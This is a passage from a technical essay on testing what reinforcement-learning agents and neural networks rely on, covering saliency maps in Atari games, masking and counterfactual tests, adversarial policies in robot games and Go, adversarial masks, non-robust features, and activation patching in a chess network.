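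One experiment in Breakout shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel but kept its shape. If the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, the saliency should have moved with it almost unchanged. Instead, the saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle's position on the right could have explained this, so a second test moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern still didn't carry over.

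This is good evidence against the claim that the saliency comes from the tunnel alone, wherever it is. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the experiment measured saliency and not where the ball went. The agent could still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them. A direct test would start games from the shifted states and count how often the ball enters the tunnel.

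In Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, as we would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues compared distance and saliency over 1,000 frames and reported no correlation, but their figures are less clear. The hypothesis predicts a negative correlation. With object maps, the correlation was −0.275 for one of the five enemies, and with the blurred maps, it was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five.

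They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. This is a better test, because in ordinary play an enemy's distance may vary along with other things that affect its saliency. The correlations with object maps were now all between −0.063 and 0.039. Judging from the p-values, four of the enemies had only about 110 to 150 measurements each, so the test could have missed a weak dependence, though it would probably have detected a correlation of −0.275.

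This experiment also tests the map, not the agent's ability to avoid enemies. A researcher could test that ability by putting an enemy on the agent's path and counting how often the agent turns away.

### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The game is deterministic, so an agent could in principle use the score to look up its next move. To test whether the agent did this, Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 games for each. They measured how much the reward and the score's saliency differed from their values over an unaltered game, then correlated the two differences.

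| Manipulation | Displayed score | Correlation with object maps |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random | Becomes a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed | Stays at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 |
| Decreasing | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 |

All four manipulations changed the accumulated reward, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to normal. Someone looking only at the saliency maps would therefore have had little idea that the agent was playing differently.

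The paper describes the correlations as insignificant for all but one manipulation, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for all except the fixed score. The correlations still give little support to the saliency maps, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for only 7.5% of the variation. The p-values are also too small, because they match a calculation that wrongly treats 1,000 successive time steps as independent.

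Early deaths may have created some of the correlation. After an agent died, the researchers held its reward constant and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps. This put both quantities below their normal course at the same time, whatever the agent had been responding to. With the blurred maps, all four correlations were slightly negative.

### What would show that the agent follows the score

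If only the displayed digits changed, the change in play proves that the agent's behavior functionally depends on them, but not that the agent used the score as a guide. In training, the score rose as the player filled in more of the board. It never fell from 3,000, and a random score, though an ordinary number, almost never fits the board. A network could play badly simply because such screens are unfamiliar.

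The further condition is that a wrong score should lead to a particular wrong move. The test uses pairs of moments from normal games at which the agent has the same moves available but chooses differently:

1. Restore the first moment and display the score from the second.
2. Record whether the agent makes its usual move from the second moment.
3. Repeat with a score from a third moment at which the agent usually does something else, and count the same move again.

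Step 3 measures how often a wrong score leads to that move through confusion alone. Suppose in 300 pairs the agent makes the second moment's move 40% of the time when it sees that moment's score, and 15% when it sees the third moment's score. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.5 if the pairs are independent, so confusion alone can't explain it.

To show that training created this dependence, the researcher would also train agents with meaningless scores and run the same test on them.

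Networks that play Atari games usually receive the last four frames, so the altered score has to appear in all of them. Amidar's reward comes from changes in the score, so the researcher must either change only the displayed score or calculate the reward from the true score.

### Is the edited game still playable?

A policy can also fail because an edit makes the game harder. Witty and colleagues checked this by training a new agent on each of their edited versions of Amidar. The new agents' rewards, as a share of what the original agent earned in the original game, were:

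| Edit | Reward of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|
| Add a line segment | 94% |
| Start the player elsewhere | 90% |
| Fill in one to four segments | 77% |
| Shift one enemy along its track | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |

The first four versions were clearly playable. The last figure is odd because fewer enemies should make the game easier. That agent's training may have gone wrong. The original agent mostly stood still when the researchers filled in segments or moved its starting position. It probably failed because these versions were unfamiliar rather than difficult, since other agents could play them well. Agents whose training episodes began with 50 random actions also earned almost twice as much on the edited versions.

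Blüml and colleagues used people as the control. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games, then played both the original and an edited version. Their scores were higher on the edited version in 13 games and lower in two. Agents trained with IMPALA, which coped best of the standard algorithms, lost more than half their performance on the edited version in 10 of the 15 games.

They conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts, but the experiment shows only that the edited games weren't too hard for people. In one version of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the cars stand still. This makes crossing trivial for a person, but an agent that has only seen moving cars may never have learned what to do.

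Agents given lists of objects instead of pixels were unaffected by colour changes but still did badly after most gameplay changes. Unfamiliar pixels therefore can't fully explain the failures, though an object list can also contain unfamiliar combinations.

Their more specific edit of Pong freezes the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The paddle still looks normal, but its height no longer indicates the ball's. If the agent uses the paddle to estimate the ball's height, it should lose points and tend to miss on the side where the frozen paddle is. A researcher could count those misses.

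### One changed action or a whole game

The altered scores in Amidar stayed on screen for up to 1,000 steps. Over that many steps, early mistakes can lead to more mistakes, as they do for policies trained by imitation. When that happens, the drop in reward overstates how much the feature matters in ordinary play.

Let $g_t(s)$ be the return that a policy loses if a researcher masks the feature for a single decision in state $s$ at step $t$ and then removes the mask. Let $J$ be the average return without the mask and $J_m$ the average return when the mask stays on. For a policy without memory, a standard identity in reinforcement learning gives

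$$J-J_m=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_m^t}\big[g_t(s)\big],$$

where $d_m^t$ is the distribution of states at step $t$ of the masked runs. Averaging the same losses over ordinary runs gives

$$G=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t}\big[g_t(s)\big].$$

The two sums differ only in which states they average over, so any gap between $J-J_m$ and $G$ arises because the masked policy visits different states.

For example, a robot might walk along a ledge for 100 steps, with a 1% chance of straying from its path at each step where one sensor is masked. If the sensor is working again by the next step, the robot recovers and loses 1 point. If the mask stays on, the robot falls after half of its strays, losing 50 points and ending the run, and loses 1 point for each of the others. $G$ is then 1 point, but with the mask on throughout, the robot falls in $1-0.995^{100}\approx39\%$ of runs and loses about 20 points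 on average. Both figures are correct, because $G$ measures the sensor's value on the robot's normal path, whereas the 20 points are the loss if the sensor breaks for good.

Four measurements separate the effects:

1. *Replay recorded states.* Give the policy recorded observations with and without the mask, and count the changed actions. None of these changes has consequences.
2. *Mask for one step.* Restore the simulator to a recorded state, mask a single decision, and let the policy continue with the feature visible. Compare this with an unmasked run from the same state and random seed.
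3. *Mask throughout.* Keep the mask on for the whole run and measure the return.
4. *Remove the mask partway.* Stop a masked run after, say, 50 steps, make the feature visible again, and let the policy finish.

If one-step masks lower the return only slightly and a permanent mask lowers it a lot, most of the loss comes from accumulated changes or from states that the policy doesn't normally reach. If the return stays low in the fourth test, the policy was already in a bad state when the feature came back. The gap can also be negative, because a run that has already failed can't fail again.

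After a one-step mask, the researcher has to restore every altered frame, since it would otherwise stay in the input for several steps. If the policy has an internal memory, the researcher also needs to run a version of the test that restores the memory.

Beechey and colleagues define Shapley values for a single state and a global measure that hides features in every state. The single-state version hides the features each time the agent visits that state, so it can mask more than one step.

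Changing one action can affect the outcome both directly and by changing later decisions. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate these effects in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, using a simulator where a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis. They estimated that one failed treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the patient had received drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation at step 10. They attribute 37.4 percentage points of this to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 44.6 to the effect on the patient's condition.

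A researcher can ask the same question about a mask by changing one action and then replaying the later actions from the original run. If the return still falls, the changed action alone caused the drop. But Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the effect with later actions held fixed and the effect through later actions don't always add up to the total effect. They make the sum exact by measuring the first effect in reverse, starting from the altered run. Their result also depends on an assumption about which chance events would have happened anyway.

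### Generating states without an editable simulator

When a robot works in a real kitchen, researchers have no stored state to edit. They can rearrange the kitchen by hand, but each arrangement takes time, so they also train models to generate altered observations. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations to reinforcement-learning agents only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

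In one of several game examples in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), removing a shark from a Seaquest state changed the agent's action from moving down and firing to moving down and to the right. This fits the idea that the agent was shooting at the shark, but one state can't rule out a reaction to some oddity in the altered image. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses a model that runs backwards to generate an earlier state from which the agent would have taken the action a user expected. In a user study, these states made people significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. The study measured people's understanding and didn't directly test whether each generated state was realistic.

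A generator can also be fat-handed, changing more than the researcher intended. When used to remove a cup, for example, it may also slightly move the plate or change the lighting. One check is to pass the original image through the generator without requesting an edit. If the policy's action changes, the generator disrupts the policy even without an edit. Another check is to request an edit of similar size to something irrelevant, as with a control mask.

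For robots, the largest test is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team. The team edits images of real scenes to add new objects, backgrounds or distractions, fills in matching views for the other cameras, and uses a video model to predict what happens as the policy acts. They checked the system against more than 1,600 real-world trials, covering eight versions of the policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. Comparing the same policy with and without an added distraction is close to changing the environment itself. But a video model that matches real trials on overall performance can still be wrong about the effect of a particular object.

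Generated runs also need to hold random events constant, which a simulator does by reusing the random seed. *Look Back* (2026) reports progress on this with Chrome Dino, a game about a dinosaur that jumps over obstacles. A model trained only on recorded play could predict the result of a different action while preserving the random events of the original run. The paper uses these predictions to train policies, but a researcher could also use them to estimate how much a mask hurt performance by changing one action.

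Longer generated runs are less trustworthy when the policy behaves unusually. *WorldGym* (2025) compared a learned model's estimates of a robot policy's success with results from a conventional simulator. The estimate was close for the policy OpenVLA on one set of tasks. After the researchers added noise to OpenVLA's actions, the learned model substantially overestimated the policy's success, apparently because it tended to generate successful outcomes for unfamiliar actions. A masked policy may also produce unfamiliar actions, so a generated run could show it succeeding where it would really fail, making the feature seem less important than it is. Generating a single altered observation and recording only the policy's next action avoids this problem, because the learned model doesn't have to predict what the action does.

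## Separate adversarial effects from loss of information

An adversarial effect is a large change in action caused by an input value that exploits a weakness of the network. Another agent can cause one just by moving, because its movement changes what the policy observes. If someone trains that agent to make the policy fail, it may find postures that lead the policy to take very bad actions. In a masking test, an adversarial effect can look just like the loss of useful information.

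In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used a mask to separate adversarial effects from loss of information. They took policies that another team had trained to play two-player games in a physics simulator. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins. The policies had learned by playing against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's network fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, with a reward that depended only on whether the blocker won or lost.

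The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The runner fell over without the new blocker touching it.

### Masking the runner's view

Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's joint positions in the runner's observations with fixed values from a typical starting position. They did not change the runner's network or either blocker.

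| Blocker | Wins against the seeing runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained adversary | 86% | 1% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so its standard error is at most 1.6 points. But all four figures involve the same runner, because the other team had released only one for this game. The trend was similar in the other games but less clear.

The result for the adversary is easier to interpret. Masking raised the runner's wins from 14% to 99%. A perfect reasoner playing a fixed opponent never does worse for having more information, so the runner must have been responding badly to what it saw. The strangeness of the masked input doesn't readily explain the improvement, since strange inputs normally disrupt a policy. The fixed position may have helped by accident, for example if the runner usually responds to a blocker at the starting position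 by running straight ahead, which would be enough to beat an opponent lying on the ground. Even then, the adversary had been winning through the runner's view of the adversary's body, because the mask changed only that view.

The normal blocker's rise from 47% to 78% has two possible explanations. The masked runner can't see which way the blocker is moving, so it has lost information that would help it get past. Masking also fixes the blocker's position in the runner's inputs, which becomes increasingly wrong as the game goes on. When the robots collide, the runner's contact forces reflect the impact while its other inputs still show the blocker at the start. The runner would almost never have encountered that combination in training, so some of the 31-point rise may be an artefact of masking.

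With the same mask on, the runner reached the line in 99% of games against the adversary, a blocker on the ground, so the mask doesn't prevent it from running. A large artefact of masking would have to depend on something the normal blocker does, such as standing in the way or making contact.

### Random and motionless opponents

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would defeat these policies, using one that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the two sumo games, so the adversary's posture must have affected the runner in some way beyond being unusual. The two simple opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games in a penalty shootout, but they may have confused the kicker, or the kicker may often miss anyway.

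These opponents don't show that the mask is harmless, because the mask can make the opponent's observed position disagree with the contact the runner feels. A limp robot looks unusual, but its observed position still agrees with any contact.

The runner's internal activity was also unusual when it faced the adversary. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 numbers from the runner's network at each step and fitted a statistical model to those from games against a normal opponent. Under this model, the activity was least likely against the adversary, but only slightly more likely against the random opponent. Since the random opponent almost never won in You Shall Not Pass, unusual activity alone can't explain the runner's defeats. In one sumo game, activity against some normal opponents was as unlikely as activity against the random opponent.

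*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes the adversary's postures as lying within the range of naturally occurring data. They are natural in that a robot body can adopt them, but they are apparently far from what the runner encountered in training. A researcher should therefore distinguish between postures that are physically possible and postures that are familiar to the policy.

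### Runs that could explain the normal blocker's gain

Gleave and colleagues used only one kind of replacement, a fixed starting position. The following runs are proposals:

1. *Positions from recorded normal games.* Use marginal sampling, taking each replacement from the same time step of another game. This avoids showing a blocker that is still at the start late in the game.
2. *Whole sequences from other games.* Copy the blocker's movements from start to finish. The runner will then see a believable blocker, but one that doesn't respond to it.
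3. *Several fixed positions.* Repeat the original test with perhaps 20 positions from different stages of play. If the normal blocker's win rate ranges from 55% to 95%, the original 78% mostly reflects the choice of position.
4. *A runner trained without the view.* Train it against the same range of opponents as the original and test it against the normal blocker.

The second run matters most in the other games, where the policies have memory and could notice that an opponent never moves. The runner in You Shall Not Pass has no memory and doesn't observe its opponent's velocity, so it can't tell from any single step whether the blocker is frozen or moving. Drawing a new position at every step could still make the runner's actions jerky, which copied sequences would avoid.

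However, a copied sequence can mislead the runner as well as deprive it of information. The runner may dodge left around a blocker that isn't there and run into the real one. A win rate above 78% for the normal blocker would therefore not prove that masking with a fixed position had few side effects.

If a runner trained without the view also lost about 78% of its games, lost information could explain the whole 31-point difference. If it lost only 50%, the original runner's extra losses could come from an artefact or from a learned habit of relying on the view. Retraining alone can't distinguish these two causes, but if the blocker won less often when the runner was given recorded positions, that would point to an artefact.

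*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports a different masking test in two-player games, which replaces the adversary's view of the victim with zeros to measure how well the adversary plays without it. This test doesn't help explain the masked runner's losses to a normal blocker.

### A robot that freezes for no useful reason

The opponent's position is useful information in You Shall Not Pass, but *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) tested a task where the other agent's position is useless. A simulated robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walked around on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The robot observed exact positions, including the human's, rather than images it could misread.

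Lim and Soh trained five robots with different seeds alongside a human that moved at random. The robots then scored close to the maximum of 6. But when the researchers trained new humans to lower the robots' scores, average scores fell by as much as 126%, dropping below zero because every step carries a small penalty. Typically, the human loitered near the edge of the map and the robot stopped moving.

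The random human had covered little of the map during training. When Lim and Soh instead used a human that kept walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time, the problem disappeared, and every average score was between 5.27 and 5.60, even against trained adversaries. The networks still gave weight to the human's position but had apparently learned to respond to it harmlessly.

This is good evidence of an adversarial effect from a feature that carries no useful information. Masking the human's position would probably make little difference when the human moves at random, and would probably restore the robot's score against an adversary. Lim and Soh didn't run that test, but this result would differ from the runner's, because masking also made the runner do worse against a normal opponent.

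To test how an adversary wins, it is sometimes better to block the victim's suspected mistake than to mask its input. Hiding some of the stones from a Go program, for example, would give it a different position to play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a program playing without search lost 247 of 250 games by passing too early, while estimating its chance of winning at over 99.5%. The researchers left the board visible and added a hard-coded defence against this kind of passing. The result confirmed that the adversary had been winning because of these early passes.

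### Masks that become adversarial

A researcher can also create an adversarial effect by accident while looking for important features. Some methods search for the smallest mask that changes a network's output the most. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, introduced a well-known version for image classifiers. Let $m(u)$ be 1 if pixel $u$ stays and 0 if it is deleted, with values in between allowed. Their basic search minimises

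$$\lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+f_c(\Phi(x;m)),$$

where $\Phi(x;m)$ is the masked image, $f_c$ is the network's score for the original class and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for deleting pixels. For a policy, $f_c$ could be the probability of the original action.

The search can succeed without hiding anything important. In one example, the mask created sharp patterns in the sky instead of deleting a pole. In another, it added swirls around the rim of a cup. Constant colours and noise produced these patterns more easily than blur because they can create sharp contrasts.

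A simple calculation shows how a search can combine many meaningless effects. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and deleting any one of them shifts the score by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Suppose also that the shifts are independent and add up. Deleting a random half of the pixels then typically changes the score by about $0.01\sqrt{5000}\approx0.7$. On any one image, random masks share many of their deleted pixels, so their effects vary with a standard deviation of only 0.5. The most damaging of 1,000 such masks lowers the score by about 1.6 on average. But a search that deletes exactly the pixels with negative shifts lowers it by

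$$10{,}000\times\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx40.$$

Each pixel in this example has little effect, and the deleted pixels have only the signs of their effects in common. The more pixels the search can adjust, the more of these small effects it can combine. Gleave and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sumo game. Their adversaries won far less often when the players were four-legged robots, where the opponent's position had 15 dimensions, than when they were humanoids, where it had 24. The bodies also differed in shape and stability, so dimension may not be the only cause.

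### Restricting the search

Fong and Vedaldi's main remedy is to make the mask smooth and test it on slightly shifted images. The full version minimises

$$\lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau);m))\big].$$

The second term penalises abrupt changes in the mask, with $\beta$ controlling how heavily large jumps count. The third averages the network's score over small random shifts $\tau$, so a pattern that works only at one exact position has less effect. The method also optimises a 28 by 28 mask and enlarges it eight times. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes all three measures as ways to prevent adversarial solutions.

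In the calculation above, forcing the search to delete pixels in blocks of 64 would reduce its best result from 40 to about 5, because the shifts within a block often have opposite signs and partly cancel. But a coarse mask can't cover a tiny object, such as a 2-by-2-pixel Pong ball, without also covering some of what surrounds it.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the mask's area and chooses the mask from a set of smooth shapes. Fixing the area removes the need to balance the mask's size against its effect.

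Another option is to average over many masks instead of choosing the best one. RISE, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises, runs the network on many randomly masked copies of an image and gives each pixel the average score from the masks that left it visible. The robot heatmaps from the Interventional Significance Score are computed in much the same way. Averaging prevents one mask that scores well by chance from determining the result, but every random mask may still produce an image unfamiliar to the network.

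The replacement can vary too. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for a small region that preserves a network's output when the rest of the image changes. They fill the rest with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same image, then crop, rotate and recolour the result at random. The mask has a separate value for every pixel and no smoothness penalty, so these variations provide most of the protection against adversarial effects. They claim only that the region is sufficient "within the optimization composite", meaning with their particular mixture of replacements.

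A stricter test would use a replacement that wasn't used in the search for the mask. To test a policy, a researcher could find a mask by blurring parts of the image, then keep that mask fixed and fill the same region with patches from recorded games. If the action still changes, the effect doesn't depend on blur. The researcher should also compare the result with control masks, because recorded patches can produce combinations that are impossible in the game.

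### Comparing with random search

Any method that tries 1,000 masks and reports the most effective one will find a larger effect than a single random mask does, so the fair baseline is the best of 1,000 random masks. Hase and colleagues compared several search methods with random search on text classifiers, limiting each method to about 1,000 passes through the network. Only their own method, parallel local search, consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random masks, repeatedly tries small changes to each, and keeps a change only if the score improves.

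The table shows the average drop in confidence, in percentage points, after removing the words each search selected.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, random search | Ordinary network, local search | Trained on masked text, random search | Trained on masked text, local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.4 | 88.0 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 55.8 | 72.8 | 31.6 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.8 | 56.3 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
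| FEVER | 32.5 | 37.7 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 35.3 | 40.0 | 22.2 | 27.0 |

A gradient-based search similar to Fong and Vedaldi's did worse than random search on all five datasets. On BoolQ, for example, its masks lowered an ordinary network's confidence by only 30.0 points. A researcher who used only that method would have missed much more damaging masks.

Scores are higher for ordinary networks, which haven't trained on masked text, than for networks that have. But local search's advantage over random search is nearly the same for both. On BoolQ, it is 17.0 points for ordinary networks and 16.2 for those trained on masked text. So the advantage probably doesn't come mainly from masked text being unfamiliar.

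Even if an optimised mask lowers the score more than random search does, it may not cover a feature the network uses on ordinary inputs. In the example with 10,000 pixels, the optimised mask lowered the score by 40 and the best of 1,000 random masks lowered it by 1.6, yet the optimised mask covered no meaningful feature. Random search shows how much of the effect could come from trying many masks. Ruling out an adversarial pattern requires other evidence, such as tests with held-out replacements.

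### Brittle features can be useful

An adversarial effect and genuine reliance can also be the same thing. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image classifiers learn patterns that really predict the right answer but are so faint that a tiny change can reverse them. With two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, they call a pattern $f$ useful if, on average,

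$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still predicts the class after an adversary makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A useful but non-robust pattern passes the first test and fails the second for every positive $\gamma$. It is predictive, but an adversary can reverse what it indicates.

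To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues changed training images very slightly so that a trained network put each one in a chosen wrong class. For example, the network might classify a picture as a cat even though it still looked like a dog to people. The researchers then labelled each image with its wrong class and trained a new network only on these images. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

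The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly when the wrong training labels were chosen at random. Its accuracy was 43.7% when all images from the same class got the same wrong label, which meant that the features people could see consistently predicted the wrong class. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The slight changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in real photographs.

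Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. But they distinguish these cases from what they call adversarial bugs, which exploit a flaw in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that other kinds of adversarial examples exist.

To tell the two apart, Crawford and colleagues use four more networks trained from other seeds and measure how much their average prediction changes between the original and altered images. They divide this change by the typical change between real images of the two classes to get a score. A score near 1 means the other networks also treat the image as having changed class, and a score near 0 suggests a bug in the attacked network. Among successful attacks on an ordinary network, 39.6% scored below 0.10 when each pixel could change by up to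 3 levels out of 255, but only 0.2% did when the limit was 8 levels.

Randomly varying the image also helps separate brittle features from quirks of a particular network. Crawford and colleagues cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the altered images. Images altered by ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but those altered by attacks designed not to affect the other networks kept it only 3.9% of the time. Fong and Vedaldi's random shifts may therefore remove many of a network's quirks while leaving brittle features in place, which would be useful for finding out what the network relies on.

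Testing other seeds is less reliable for policies. Crawford and colleagues warn that their assumption may fail when performance varies a lot between training runs, which is common in reinforcement learning. Attacks can also transfer between policies. An adversary trained against one of Lim and Soh's robots lowered another's score by 6.05, even though the human's position carried no useful information for either robot. The robots had all trained with the same limited range of human movements, so a shared gap in training could explain the transfer.

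In You Shall Not Pass, the runner's genuine reliance and an adversarial effect may involve the same feature. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further on an equal mix of games against the adversary and the normal blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the normal blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. They suggest that the original runner may have used features that help against a normal opponent but are easy to manipulate. The further training could also have made the runner slightly worse in ordinary games for other reasons. Giving the runner the same amount of further training against the normal blocker alone would be a useful control.

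## Check interventions on the network's internal activity

Besides masking a network's input, researchers can replace its activations, the numbers it computes internally, to find out which parts carry a feature's information. With the runner in You Shall Not Pass, for example, they could leave the observation unchanged and replace the activity of units that respond to the blocker. Unfamiliar activations cause the same problem as unfamiliar observations. The later layers learned only from activity that the earlier layers produced, so if a replacement creates a different kind of activity, the output may show only how the later layers extrapolate.

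The common methods differ mainly in what they put in:

- *Zero ablation* sets the chosen activity to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over many inputs.
- *Resampled ablation* copies it from a run on another input, drawn at random.
- *Activation patching* copies it from a run on an input that the researcher chose for comparison, usually one that differs in a single respect. Some researchers use the two names interchangeably.
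- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a direction in the activity that encodes a variable. It keeps the network fixed and adjusts the direction until copying only the activity along it, from one run to another, produces the output that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

For a direction $\mathbf v$ of length 1, patching from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

$$h_B' = h_B+(\mathbf v\cdot h_A-\mathbf v\cdot h_B)\,\mathbf v,$$

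where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations in the two runs. Everything perpendicular to $\mathbf v$ keeps its value from $B$.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, patched the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a search through future moves, but they ran the network alone to find out whether it had learned to look ahead by itself. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

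They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a much smaller network doesn't. For each one they needed a comparison board that changes the best move for a subtle reason, and they found it automatically:

1. Make a few hundred altered boards by adding or removing one pawn, or by moving one other piece, and discard illegal positions.
2. Keep the boards on which Leela gives the original best move a probability below 10%.
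3. Discard boards on which the small network's log odds for that move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall by more than 0.2. These often have an obvious cause, such as a pawn attacking the square the piece moves to.
4. Discard boards that Leela rates as much better for the player, since some other move has probably become very strong.
5. From the rest, take the board that changes the small network's move probabilities least.

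They then ran Leela on the original board and copied in the activity of one square in one layer from the altered board. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply unexpectedly mattered. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Among the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's own target, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

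The control is strict because it uses the largest of 61 effects. Every copied value also comes from a legal position that differs by one piece. But patching a square has no effect if its activity is the same for both boards, and the comparison doesn't adjust for how much each square's activity differed.

Some of their other experiments used zero ablation. One zeroed the attention weight that controls how much information passes from the later move's square to the first move's square. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same part of the network at once. Attention weights normally add up to 1 for each square, so zeroing a large one can leave an unnatural total. Unnatural totals are unlikely to explain the result, because zeroing the other weights disturbs far more totals and does less harm. However,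 in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, zeroing the other weights had the larger effect.

Jenner and colleagues also had a masking problem. The original network receives the past eight board positions, and altered boards have no history. They tried filling the history with zeros, copies of the current board and invented positions. This usually changed the output little but sometimes a lot, for reasons they couldn't identify. They therefore fine-tuned the network to behave the same with or without a history, and the new version played equally well. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses this version too. Strictly speaking, all these results are about the fine-tuned network, although some internal parts the researchers had already interpreted seemed to work as before.

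Look-ahead may not always decide the move, even when a patching result is sound. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the experiments on puzzles where, it argues, learned priors override the look-ahead.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined how far such replacements take a network from its natural activity. They call any departure from it divergence. Suppose two units' natural activity fills a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. The points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ both lie on the edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, or 41% farther out than the edge. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates always avoids divergence only if every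 combination of the units' natural values is itself natural. Marginal sampling of input features has the same limitation.

They then tested three methods on language models from the Llama family: DAS, adding the difference between the average activity for two kinds of input, and rebuilding the activity from a dictionary of learned patterns. All three moved the activity further from the natural distribution than variation among natural samples could explain. The experiments don't show what share of interventions leave the normal range, so "common" here means that every method they tried produced such shifts.

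Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. When the next layer multiplies the activity $h$ by a matrix $W$, any change $v$ with $Wv=0$ has no effect, because $W(h+v)=Wh$. Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. The intervention may then produce the expected answer through that pathway instead of the ones the network normally uses.

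Their worked example has three units whose outputs add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural patterns of activity. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to each class-B pattern.

| Activity | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, natural | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2, natural | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 and B2, natural | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
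| B1 after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Halfway between A1 and A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network now classifies both class-B patterns as A. For B1, this happens through unit 3, which no natural input activates, so the intervention clearly produces the right output by the wrong mechanism. For B2, it happens through unit 1, as it does for A1, so Grant and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the intervention works only through the unnatural route.

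They also move the altered activity to the nearest mixture of A1 and A2. The effect disappears, and they take this to confirm that divergence caused it. But the nearest mixture is the halfway point for both patterns, and the network doesn't classify that point as A either, so the procedure would remove the effect whichever unit produced it.

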